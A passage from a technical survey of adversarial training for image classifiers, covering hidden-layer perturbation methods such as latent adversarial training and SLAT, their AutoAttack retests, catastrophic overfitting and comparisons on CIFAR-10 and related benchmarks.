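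At a budget of ε = 0.02, the network trained with stored gradients alone is more accurate than the one trained on pixels (88.0% against 86.4%), because it starts from a higher clean accuracy and loses little of it. At 0.04 the two are nearly equal, and at larger budgets the network trained on pixels is more accurate.

The third and fifth rows differ in where the gradients come from. FGSM gradients computed on the current batch give 0.6 points less clean accuracy than stored ones, but about five points more accuracy under an FGSM attack at ε = 0.1. The stored gradients, which take less computation, were therefore at least as good for regularisation.

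The budgets are hard to compare with those in later papers because it is unclear which pixel scale ε applies to. The networks in the main experiments received standardised pixels, with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation, which on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full pixel range. If ε applies to standardised pixels, 0.1 is roughly 6/255, a little below the common budget of 8/255. If ε applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.1 is about 26/255.

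FGSM is also the only pixel attack in the comparison, and its single long step can miss adversarial examples that PGD would find. For example, in *Associative Adversarial Learning Based on Selective Attack* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM scored 92.55% on clean images and 82.40% under FGSM, but 41.64% under PGD.

The score of 77.1% for pixel training may fall considerably under a stronger attack, because that network was trained on the same kind of altered image used in the test. The layerwise networks were not trained on FGSM images, so they can't have adapted to them in the same way. But their gradients at the pixels may still be misleading, and only an iterative attack or one without gradients could detect this. Without such a test, even the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The table does support a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM.

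### Mixing clean and perturbed features

*Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced A-FAN, a method that uses clean and perturbed activations together. A-FAN computes perturbations at chosen layers by taking gradient steps on the activations, or features. It then combines perturbations of different strengths so that later layers receive both mild and severe changes.

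In its second stage, A-FAN transfers some properties of the perturbed features to the clean ones. Batch normalisation already computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel, the set of activations that one convolutional filter produces. Let μ and σ be these values for clean features, and μ_adv and σ_adv the values for perturbed features. A-FAN changes a clean activation h to

h′ = σ_adv · (h − μ)/σ + μ_adv

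For example, if a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 after the attack, a clean activation of 3 becomes 1.2 × (3 − 2)/1 + 2.5 = 3.7. Every activation keeps its rank within the channel, which preserves the pattern in the image, but the channel's mean and standard deviation now match those the attack produced. The later layers then have to classify the image correctly despite the shift.

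An earlier method of using adversarial images to improve clean accuracy normalised clean and adversarial images separately, each with its own mean and variance, because the two have different statistics and mixing them seemed to harm clean accuracy. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) found that separate normalisation was unnecessary and that a small number of weights specific to each kind of image was enough. A-FAN mixes the two further by deliberately giving clean features the statistics of adversarial ones.

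Chen and colleagues tested A-FAN on three tasks. For classification, they used ResNets and EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks designed to need little computation, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For object detection, which draws a box around each object and names it, they used Faster R-CNN. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, they used DeepLab V3+. The detection and segmentation datasets included Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. A-FAN improved the results on all three tasks, whereas the 2018 experiments had covered only classification.

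Chen and colleagues got the best results when they perturbed particular modules and layers of each network. Choosing the layers and perturbation strengths by hand takes many trial runs. ALFA, a related method from 2021, also trains on clean and adversarial features together, and its variant L-ALFA learns the perturbation strength for each layer during training.

### One perturbation for each class

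Li's 2026 method, Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA), uses the same perturbation for every image of a class. In balanced datasets, LPA uses three PGD steps to search for a perturbation that makes the training examples harder by raising the loss if the network's current accuracy on the class is below average, or easier by lowering the loss otherwise.

Li's results for WRN-28-10 can be compared with those from 2018 because the architecture and datasets are the same. The table lists test errors. LPL is an earlier method that perturbs the class scores directly, and Manifold Mixup trains on blends of two images' hidden activations.

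| Training of WRN-28-10 | Source of the figures | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original 2016 paper | 4.00% | 19.25% |
| Dropout | Original 2016 paper | 3.89% | 18.85% |
| Stored gradients, joint | Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa | 3.62% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary | Li | 3.89% | 18.85% |
| Dropout | Li | 3.52% | 18.12% |
| Manifold Mixup | Li | 3.38% | 17.65% |
| LPL | Li | 3.28% | 17.08% |
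| LPA | Li | 3.06% | 16.48% |

LPA has the lowest error on both datasets. But Li's figures for ordinary training are identical to the 2016 figures for dropout on both, which suggests that they come from the older paper and are mislabeled. If so, the improvement from 18.85% to 16.48% does not compare two networks that Li trained in the same way. Comparisons between LPA and the other methods in Li's own rows are more reliable, and they show smaller differences. LPA's error is 0.6 points lower than LPL's on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points lower than Manifold Mixup's. The list also lacks the most relevant comparison, an ordinary adversarial perturbation computed separately for each image, so it does not show whether the improvement comes from either sharing a perturbation across a class or making some classes easier.

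Li perturbed one layer at a time, which separates the effect of depth from the effect of the number of layers perturbed. The 2018 experiment did not separate them. In ResNet-110, perturbing the output of the third stage gave the lowest error on CIFAR-100, and perturbing the first stage helped less. Perturbing several layers at once helped only marginally more and took about 2.5 times as long. With the third stage alone, training took about 18% longer than usual. According to Li, early layers also need smaller perturbation budgets because more layers follow them and can amplify the perturbation.

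In the standard CIFAR version of ResNet-110, only an averaging step and one linear layer follow the third stage. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected perturbations this late in a network to cause underfitting, and Li's result goes against that. It also complicates Li's explanation, which attributes part of LPA's advantage over LPL to the larger number of directions in which hidden activations can move. A linear layer turns a perturbation shared by a whole class into a fixed shift of that class's scores, and LPL can already produce any such shift. At this layer, an advantage over LPL would have to come from how LPA chooses the shift's direction and size.

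LPA also improved accuracy on images unlike those in the training set. Li trained ResNet-50 on several styles or sources of image and tested it on another. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.8% on PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and from 46.2% to 49.0% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. Every class in these tests received a perturbation that raised the loss, so they are closer to the earlier adversarial methods than the CIFAR experiments are.

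### Evidence from transformers

Li used only convolutional networks, as did Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa except in a small experiment on greyscale images. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and let each patch's activations influence those of the others. For vision transformers, the closest evidence comes from perturbations that are either not adversarial or not applied to hidden layers.

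*When Geometry Aligns* (2026) reports an experiment with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. After five more epochs of training on CIFAR-100 with ordinary data augmentation, the model's accuracy was 92.30%. Accuracy rose to 93.19% when the training also applied reflections, sometimes to the image and sometimes to the hidden activations. Enlarging the input images from 224 to 384 pixels per side barely changed accuracy, at 92.28%. The gain of 0.9 points shows that changing hidden activations can still help a network that is already accurate, although a reflection is a fixed transformation that doesn't depend on the loss.

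*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) compares random changes at different depths. Its method, DIPNet, replaces the fixed input of each layer with a sample from a learned distribution. On CIFAR-100, DIPNet improved the clean accuracy of three vision transformers with 5.5, 21.7 and 85.8 million weights. Training with Gaussian noise added to the images lowered clean accuracy, most clearly in the smallest network. This agrees with the pattern in convolutional networks, where perturbing hidden layers reduces clean accuracy less than perturbing pixels. Against FGSM attacks, DIPNet did better than training with noisy images on the two smaller transformers and worse on the largest.

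Adversarially perturbed pixels can also improve a transformer's clean accuracy if the training includes clean images. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B16 this way by 1.12 points, to 83.76%. They gave the network one classification token for clean images and another for adversarial images, where a classification token is an extra vector that collects information from all the patches. The network could share all its other weights between the two kinds of image. Blending the two tokens after training produced networks with different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore regularise a network without perturbing its hidden layers, and the clearest remaining advantage of perturbing them is that it can require much less computation.

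Random noise has had mixed effects in vision-language models, which process text as well as images. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares adding noise to the image with adding it to the hidden representation during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. Image noise gave better results on two mathematics benchmarks, WeMath and MathVerse, while hidden noise gave better results on two others, MathVision and Geo3K. Hidden noise also made the model less likely to report objects that were not in the picture. Several of these comparisons are based on a single training run.

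## Latent adversarial training of already robust classifiers

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had tested resistance to pixel attacks only with FGSM. In 2019, Kumari and colleagues tried to improve resistance to PGD. They took networks already adversarially trained on pixels and trained them a little longer, perturbing both the pixels and a hidden layer. They named the method latent adversarial training (LAT). On CIFAR-10, two epochs (passes through the training set) of LAT led to almost seven percentage points higher accuracy under PGD than two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. Later tests with AutoAttack confirmed most of this gain, but other networks trained with pixel perturbations alone reached the same level.

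### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

Kumari and colleagues began with adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. For CIFAR-10 they used the same wide ResNet as Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 95.01% after ordinary training and 87.25% after adversarial training. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 78.07% to 60.38%.

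To test a hidden layer, they treated its activations as the input. The lower part of the network, h, turned a test image into activations, and PGD then searched for a change to these activations that would make the upper part, g, output the wrong class. They repeated the test at layers spread evenly through each network, up to the one just before the class scores.

The budget at each layer was proportional to the average displacement that pixel attacks cause there. For layer i, it is

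εᵢ ∝ mean over images x of ‖hᵢ(x_adv) − hᵢ(x)‖∞

Here hᵢ is the part of the network up to layer i, and x_adv is the adversarial version of the image x. The norm is the largest change in any one activation for a given image, and the rule averages this change over the images. The formula does not specify the constant of proportionality.

On every dataset, the upper parts of the network were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the pixels. Accuracy mostly fell as the perturbation moved to deeper layers, then rose again over the last few, which Kumari and colleagues found peculiar. The rise may occur because only a few layers remain to amplify the perturbation.

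Kumari and colleagues also estimated how sensitive each part was, using a local Lipschitz constant. They added random noise to each test image and took the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Averaged over the test set, this ratio was lower for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. The upper parts showed no such pattern, which they took as further evidence that the hidden layers were fragile.

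This second measurement is weaker than the first. Random noise seldom hits the most harmful direction, so the measurement underestimates the true constant by an unknown amount. The constant of g also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without changing what the network computes. A difference between the constants measured for two networks' upper parts may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

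### When hidden-layer robustness protects against pixel attacks

Kumari and colleagues expected that a more robust g would make the whole network more robust. Whether it does depends on which activations a pixel attack can produce.

Consider a network with two pixels and two hidden units, where h = Wx and

W = [[3, 1], [1, −2]]

so that h₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can shift h₁ by up to 0.4 and h₂ by up to 0.3, but cannot choose the two shifts independently. Raising both pixels by 0.1 shifts the activations by (0.4, −0.1). Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ shifts them by (0.2, 0.3). The reachable shifts fill a parallelogram whose corners are these two points and their opposites, (−0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.3).

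A hidden-layer budget of 0.3 in the infinity norm lets each activation shift by up to 0.3 in either direction, so the allowed shifts form a square. The square excludes (0.4, −0.1), which a pixel attack can cause, and includes (0.3, 0.3), which would require x₁ to rise by about 0.129, more than the pixel budget allows.

Either mismatch can lead to a wrong conclusion about pixel attacks. Suppose g computes a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. The table shows the lowest margin that each attack can produce for two versions of g.

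| What the margin depends on | No attack | Hidden attack, budget 0.3 | Pixel attack, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The classifier that uses only h₁ withstands every hidden perturbation within the budget, but a pixel attack fools it. The classifier that uses the sum fails under the hidden attack, which can lower both activations by 0.3 at once. A pixel attack can lower the sum by only 0.5, which is too little to fool this classifier.

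Hidden-layer robustness guarantees pixel robustness if the hidden budget contains every shift that a pixel attack can cause. In the example, this takes a budget of at least 0.4. The square of shifts within that budget has an area of 0.64, while the parallelogram has an area of 0.28, so more than half of the perturbations that g must withstand are ones that no pixel attack can cause. Training against them may use up some of the network's capacity without making it more robust to pixel attacks.

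The mismatch is probably much greater in a real network. Croce and Hein list the architecture of the CIFAR-10 LAT network as WideResNet-34-10. In the standard version of this network, the first group of layers outputs 160 channels of 32 by 32 activations, or 163,840 activations computed from 3,072 pixel values. Pixel attacks can therefore produce only a small fraction of the hidden-layer perturbations that the budget allows. The budget rule also lets every activation in a layer change by the same amount, however little pixel attacks can change it.

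The rule also does not ensure that the budget is large enough. If pixel attacks in the example ended equally often at each corner of the parallelogram, the average displacement would be 0.35, and a budget of 0.35 would leave out two of the four corners. A larger constant of proportionality would include them, but it would also allow more unreachable perturbations. The average also covers only the attacks that PGD found, and another attack within the same pixel budget might move the activations further.

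The containment argument also gives a reason to expect lower accuracy at the hidden layers when the budget is generous. If the hidden budget contains every reachable shift, an attacker at the hidden layer can do everything that a pixel attacker can do, and more. The worst-case accuracy of g then cannot exceed that of the whole network, however the network was trained. Lower accuracy at the hidden layers therefore does not by itself show a weakness that an altered image could exploit.

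Kumari and colleagues supported LAT with the bound L_f ≤ L_g · L_h on Lipschitz constants. In the example, with distances measured in the infinity norm, L_h is 4. If the margin depends on h₁ + h₂, L_g is 2, so L_f is at most 8. L_f is actually 5, because h₁ + h₂ = 4x₁ − x₂.

The bound means that two insensitive parts make an insensitive network. As Kumari and colleagues noted, the converse need not hold, because a robust network can have sensitive parts. For example, a network could compute h₁ = 10x and h₂ = 9x from a single pixel x and output h₁ − h₂, which equals x. A pixel change of 0.1 shifts the output by only 0.1, because a pixel change always moves both activations in the same direction and most of the movement cancels. The same change moves h₁ by 1.0, so the budget rule might set the hidden budget at 1.0. An attacker at the hidden layer could then raise h₁ by 1.0 and lower h₂ by 1.0,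 which shifts the output by 2.0. By this measure, the hidden layer looks twenty times more fragile than the input.

### The fine-tuning procedure

LAT trains against pixel attacks and hidden-layer attacks together, so it does not depend on the containment argument alone. Starting from an adversarially trained network and one chosen layer, it repeats these steps for every batch:

1. PGD searches for a harmful change to the pixels, and the network computes the loss on the altered images, L_pixel.
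2. The lower part h computes the activations of the unaltered images at the chosen layer.
3. The budget rule sets ε for this layer from the current batch.
4. PGD searches for a harmful change to the activations within ε, and the upper part g computes the loss on the altered activations, L_hidden.
5. The optimiser updates the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The weighted sum is

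L = ω · L_pixel + (1 − ω) · L_hidden

with ω between 0 and 1. The pixel loss covers the gap in the hidden-layer objective. If h became more sensitive to the image, pixel attacks would do more damage and L_pixel would rise.

Each batch requires two PGD searches, so an epoch of LAT takes more computation than an epoch of ordinary adversarial training. The search at the hidden layer needs less computation than the other, since it runs only through g. Fine-tuning is short, lasting one epoch for SVHN, two for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and five for CIFAR-100.

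### Results on five datasets

Kumari and colleagues compared LAT with two other ways of continuing to train the same networks. One was further adversarial training on pixels, and the other was the LAT procedure with Gaussian noise instead of PGD at the hidden layer. The table gives accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the pixels, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

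| Dataset | Adversarial training | Hidden-layer noise | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

LAT had the highest accuracy under attack on all five datasets. Compared with more adversarial training, the gain was between four and seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where the starting network already resisted most attacks and the gain was 0.4 points. (In their text, Kumari and colleagues put the gain on SVHN at 8%, but their table of results shows about six points.)

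In the two controls, neither a few more epochs of the old training nor random noise at the same layer produced the gain, so the direction of the hidden perturbation mattered. But Kumari and colleagues chose the layer and the weight ω that worked best for LAT, and ordinary adversarial training has neither setting to adjust.

Clean accuracy changed much less:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Hidden-layer noise | LAT |
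|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.27% | 87.31% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% | 60.27% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 91.88% | 92.45% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.83% | 91.59% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 98.40% | 98.28% | 98.38% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LAT raised accuracy on clean images by about half a point, and accuracy under attack also rose. On SVHN, clean accuracy was 0.2 points lower with LAT than after more adversarial training and 0.8 points lower than with noise. Clean accuracy fell most on Restricted ImageNet, by about two points, while accuracy under attack rose by four. On MNIST, the difference in clean accuracy was two digits out of 10,000.

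### Choice of layer, weight and attack

The LAT results are for the best layer on each dataset. With layers numbered by relative depth, these were layer 11 for CIFAR-10, 10 for SVHN, 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and 2 for MNIST. If Kumari and colleagues picked these layers using accuracy on the test images, the results are slightly too favourable.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of layer probably has little effect. In one experiment, each training step used a layer picked at random from 5, 7, 9 and 11. The network reached 53.50% accuracy under attack, about the same as with layer 11 throughout, although its clean accuracy was 87.31% instead of 87.80%.

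When Kumari and colleagues trained on one layer at a time, robustness to pixel attacks increased with the depth of that layer and then decreased over the last few layers. Before LAT, the upper parts had shown the reverse pattern, with the lowest accuracy at fairly deep layers. They inferred that LAT helps most where g is most fragile. Fine-tuning at one layer also made most of the other upper parts more robust.

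They had the best results with ω = 0.2, but they describe this weight in two ways. In their algorithm, ω multiplies the pixel loss, so 0.2 gives the hidden-layer loss 80% of the weight. In their discussion, ω seems to be the weight of the hidden-layer loss relative to the pixel loss, which would give the hidden-layer loss less weight. They found that as ω increased, robustness rose and then levelled off, while clean accuracy began to fall. The rise in robustness is evidence for giving more weight to pixel attacks if the algorithm is right, or to hidden-layer attacks if the discussion is right.

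They also tried other attacks at the hidden layer on CIFAR-10. For PGD with a 2-norm budget, they report 88.02% accuracy under attack and 53.46% on clean images. They must have swapped the two figures, since every other run had about 87% accuracy on clean images and about 50% under attack. With the figures switched back, the result is close to the infinity-norm version's, with slightly higher clean accuracy after 2.5 epochs.

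With FGSM at the hidden layer, accuracy was 48.83% under attack and 87.26% on clean images. Kumari and colleagues considered this no improvement, although it was a point or two above the result of further adversarial training. It was well below the result of LAT with PGD. Park and Lee later developed a single-step version that worked better.

All these figures come from gradient attacks, which can overestimate robustness when a network's gradients are masked. Kumari and colleagues therefore ran three attacks that do not use the network's own gradients. In one, they made adversarial images on a separate adversarially trained network and transferred them. The other two, a bandit attack and SPSA, use the network's outputs on slightly altered images to estimate how to change the image. The LAT network withstood these attacks better than the network with only ordinary adversarial training did,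 over a range of perturbation budgets. They also built an attack that changes pixels to produce harmful hidden activations, and on CIFAR-10 it was about as strong as ten-step PGD.

### The retest with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included the CIFAR-10 LAT network in their 2020 evaluation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.12%, compared with the 53.04% that Kumari and colleagues had reported.

The original test had used many PGD steps, but Croce and Hein found that the number of steps is a poor indicator of the attack's strength. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 had lowered the LAT network's accuracy only from 53.84% to 53.04%.

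Their own version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found. In AutoAttack, the version whose loss is unaffected by rescaling is also targeted, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

The table compares the LAT network with the network from Mądry and colleagues and two later ones that used only pixel perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues published one with a software library in 2019, and Rice, Wong and Kolter published the other in 2020.

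| Network | Architecture | Clean | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | Auto-PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| LAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.80% | 53.04% | 51.80% | 49.15% | 49.12% |
| Engstrom | ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Rice | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |

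The LAT network and Mądry's have the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, so comparing them is reasonable. The LAT network is 5.1 points more robust under AutoAttack. In the original experiment, its advantage over a control with two extra epochs of adversarial training was 6.9 points, so about three quarters of the gain remains. This estimate is rough because Mądry's network did not have the extra epochs.

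The targeted attack accounts for most of the reduction. Under Auto-PGD, LAT leads Mądry's network by 7.1 points with the ordinary loss and by 4.9 with the targeted loss. But the Engstrom and Rice networks also lose between two and four points with the targeted loss, so the drop is not specific to hidden-layer perturbations.

The AutoAttack results show no sign of serious gradient masking in the LAT network. Its accuracy was 58.20% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and much lower under both versions of Auto-PGD. If the gradients had been misleading, Square Attack would probably have found adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. LAT lost 3.9 points in the evaluation, while several other defences lost more than 20.

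### Ordinary adversarial training catches up

Engstrom and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 49.25%, almost the same as LAT's 49.12%, and was trained without perturbing hidden layers. It is a ResNet-50, with roughly half as many weights as LAT's WideResNet-34-10, so size does not explain the match. Rice and colleagues' network is 4.3 points more robust than LAT, but this comparison is less direct because their network is twice as wide and 2.5 points less accurate on clean images.

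Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training can go on too long. The loss on training images keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady, but accuracy under attack on the test images gets worse. They call this robust overfitting, and they avoided it by stopping early. Kumari and colleagues may have started from networks that had also overfit in this way. If so, LAT may have helped partly by reversing the overfitting, which further training on the old objective would not do. They did not test LAT on a network whose training had stopped early, so its benefit for such networks is uncertain.

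RobustBench allows a closer comparison, because it lists several networks with LAT's architecture that were trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. TRADES, from 2019, trains on altered pixels and penalises changes in the network's predictions. Adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020, also perturbs the weights during training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) adds stronger data augmentation.

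| Training of WideResNet-34-10 | Year | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 2019 | 87.80% | 49.12% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2020 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Stronger augmentation | 2022 | 88.71% | 57.81% |

TRADES, published in the same year as LAT, is four points more robust but almost three points less accurate on clean images, and it was tested with a very slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031. The 2022 network is better than LAT on both measures, by 0.9 points on clean images and 8.7 under attack.

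### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers now have a robust accuracy of about 74% to 75% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, about 1.5 times that of LAT. In April 2026, LAT ranked 76th on RobustBench. The top network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second-ranked network, which has an extra operation that simplifies its hidden activations, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% in Bunzel's survey, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers this to 73.10%.

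Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% with a vision transformer. The transformer's clean accuracy, 95.76%, is higher than that of the ordinarily trained network Kumari and colleagues started with. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% after replacing the final layer of an existing robust network. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the new layer's prediction for an image depends on the other images in the batch and Wang tested it with a specially designed set of attacks.

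Much of the progress since LAT has come from additional training images. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply millions of them. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. It reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's images, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

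In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) perturb only the pixels, but they add a loss that pulls the classifier's hidden activations towards those of a diffusion model. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when the training data already included synthetic images.

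## Using hidden-layer gradients to make adversarial training cheaper

Multi-step LAT runs two PGD searches for every batch, which makes adversarial training slower. Park and Lee perturbed hidden layers to make training faster, and their 2021 method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), takes about as long as FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with SLAT for 105 minutes had a robust accuracy of 44.62% under AutoAttack. Training with seven-step PGD took 383 minutes and reached 48.65%, while plain FGSM training took 101 minutes and resulted in 0.00%.

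### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training ended at zero because of catastrophic overfitting, a failure of single-step adversarial training that Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter described in 2020. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within an epoch, but the network still classifies FGSM images correctly, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and most of the fall took about 75 batches. Over 100 batches during the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two had become unrelated. Accuracy under a weak version of PGD with three small steps rose to 86%, so testing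 with that attack would not have revealed the collapse.

FGSM fails in this way when the loss is no longer close to linear around the image. Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.2 + 24δ − 240δ² when a single pixel changes by δ, for δ between 0 and a budget of 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is 24, so a linear loss would reach 2.6 at δ = 0.1. The real loss there is 0.2, the same as for the unaltered image. At δ = 0.05 the loss is 0.8, so the correct class has a probability of only 45% and the network is wrong. FGSM misses this adversarial example because it changes the pixel by the full 0.1, and training on the resulting image does nothing to correct the error at 0.05. PGD would find the example because it takes shorter steps.

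Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured the gap between the real loss and the linear prediction:

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|

In the example, the gap is 2.4 for the FGSM step. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the gap rose abruptly just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which uses several steps.

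Further training does not restore robustness, because the network now classifies the altered images almost as easily as clean ones. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% in relative terms. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, where a fixed pattern in the image triggers a particular answer. On this view, the network detects the FGSM pattern rather than becoming robust to it.

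*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GradAlign, which acts directly on linearity by penalising a network when the gradients at an image and at a nearby point differ in direction. GradAlign prevents the collapse even when the allowed perturbations are large, but Park and Lee report that training with it takes three times as long as with FGSM. They wanted the same effect without the extra passes through the network.

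### One backward pass, several perturbations

SLAT perturbs the image and a chosen set of hidden layers together. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. The unaltered images pass through the network, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss at each chosen layer and at the pixels.
2. For each of these layers k, the algorithm computes a perturbation δₖ = ηₖ · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient at that layer and ηₖ is the step size.
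3. The images pass through the network again. The algorithm adds δ₀ to the pixels and each other δₖ to the activations when they reach layer k.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the resulting loss, and the optimiser updates the weights.

SLAT therefore needs as many passes as FGSM training, one pair more than Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's method with stored gradients.

Park and Lee used a Wide ResNet 28-10, which has an initial convolution (conv1) followed by three groups of layers (conv2, conv3 and conv4). They perturbed the pixels and the outputs of conv1 and conv2, using a step size of 8/255 for each.

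### A penalty on feature gradients

For small perturbations, the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each activation's change times its gradient, and the effects of the different layers add up. With K for the set of perturbed layers, including the image as layer 0, and hₖ for the activations at layer k, this gives

L(perturbed) ≈ L + Σₖ∈K δₖ · ∇L(hₖ)

Each entry of δₖ has size ηₖ and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient, so each product is ηₖ times the gradient entry's absolute value. The sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries is its 1-norm. Therefore

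L(perturbed) ≈ L + Σₖ∈K ηₖ ‖∇L(hₖ)‖₁

If a layer has three activations with gradients 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, a step of 0.1 adds 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.06 to the loss. Training on the perturbed loss therefore penalises large gradients at every layer in K, without computing the penalty separately.

The derivation assumes that the second derivatives of each layer's activations with respect to earlier ones are finite, and that the perturbations are small enough to ignore their squares and products. The products matter because the algorithm computes the perturbations of conv1 and conv2 at their original activations, but perturbing the image changes those activations before the perturbations are added. The perturbations may not be that small. In the standard network, changing every activation in conv2's output by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of about 12.7, compared with 1.7 for changing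 every pixel by the same amount.

Park and Lee argue that the penalty also makes the loss more nearly linear. The main part of the linear prediction's error depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They approximate this matrix by the outer product of the gradient with itself. Under this approximation, the error is at most the squared length of the perturbation times the squared 1-norm of the gradient, so smaller gradients lower this bound.

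This step is weak because the approximation treats the loss as flat wherever its gradient is zero. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is zero at δ = 0.05, but the curve bends there as sharply as anywhere else. The derivation also applies to plain FGSM training, which is SLAT with the image as the only perturbed layer. Li and Yu obtain the same formula for it, with a penalty of ε times the 1-norm of the pixel gradient, yet FGSM training still collapses. So the formula describes what the extra layers add to the loss, but evidence that they prevent the collapse has to come from experiments.

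After training, the SLAT network's gradients had a smaller 1-norm than the other networks' gradients at the pixels, conv1 and conv2. Rescaling the activations could also shrink the gradients at the hidden layers, but it cannot change the gradient at the pixels, so the reduction at the pixels is better evidence.

### Robustness and training time

Park and Lee used the same network for every method in the table and ran each experiment on a single graphics card. The training times are for CIFAR-10. Free-AT uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, and replays every batch eight times. FGSM-CKPT checks several points along the FGSM direction to choose a step size, and FGSM-RS starts the step from a random point. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs.

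| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 | 26.00% | 18.78% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 | 24.07% | 18.34% |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 | 23.02% | 16.38% |
| Free-AT | 76.57% | 41.02% | 119 | 18.67% | 6.06% |
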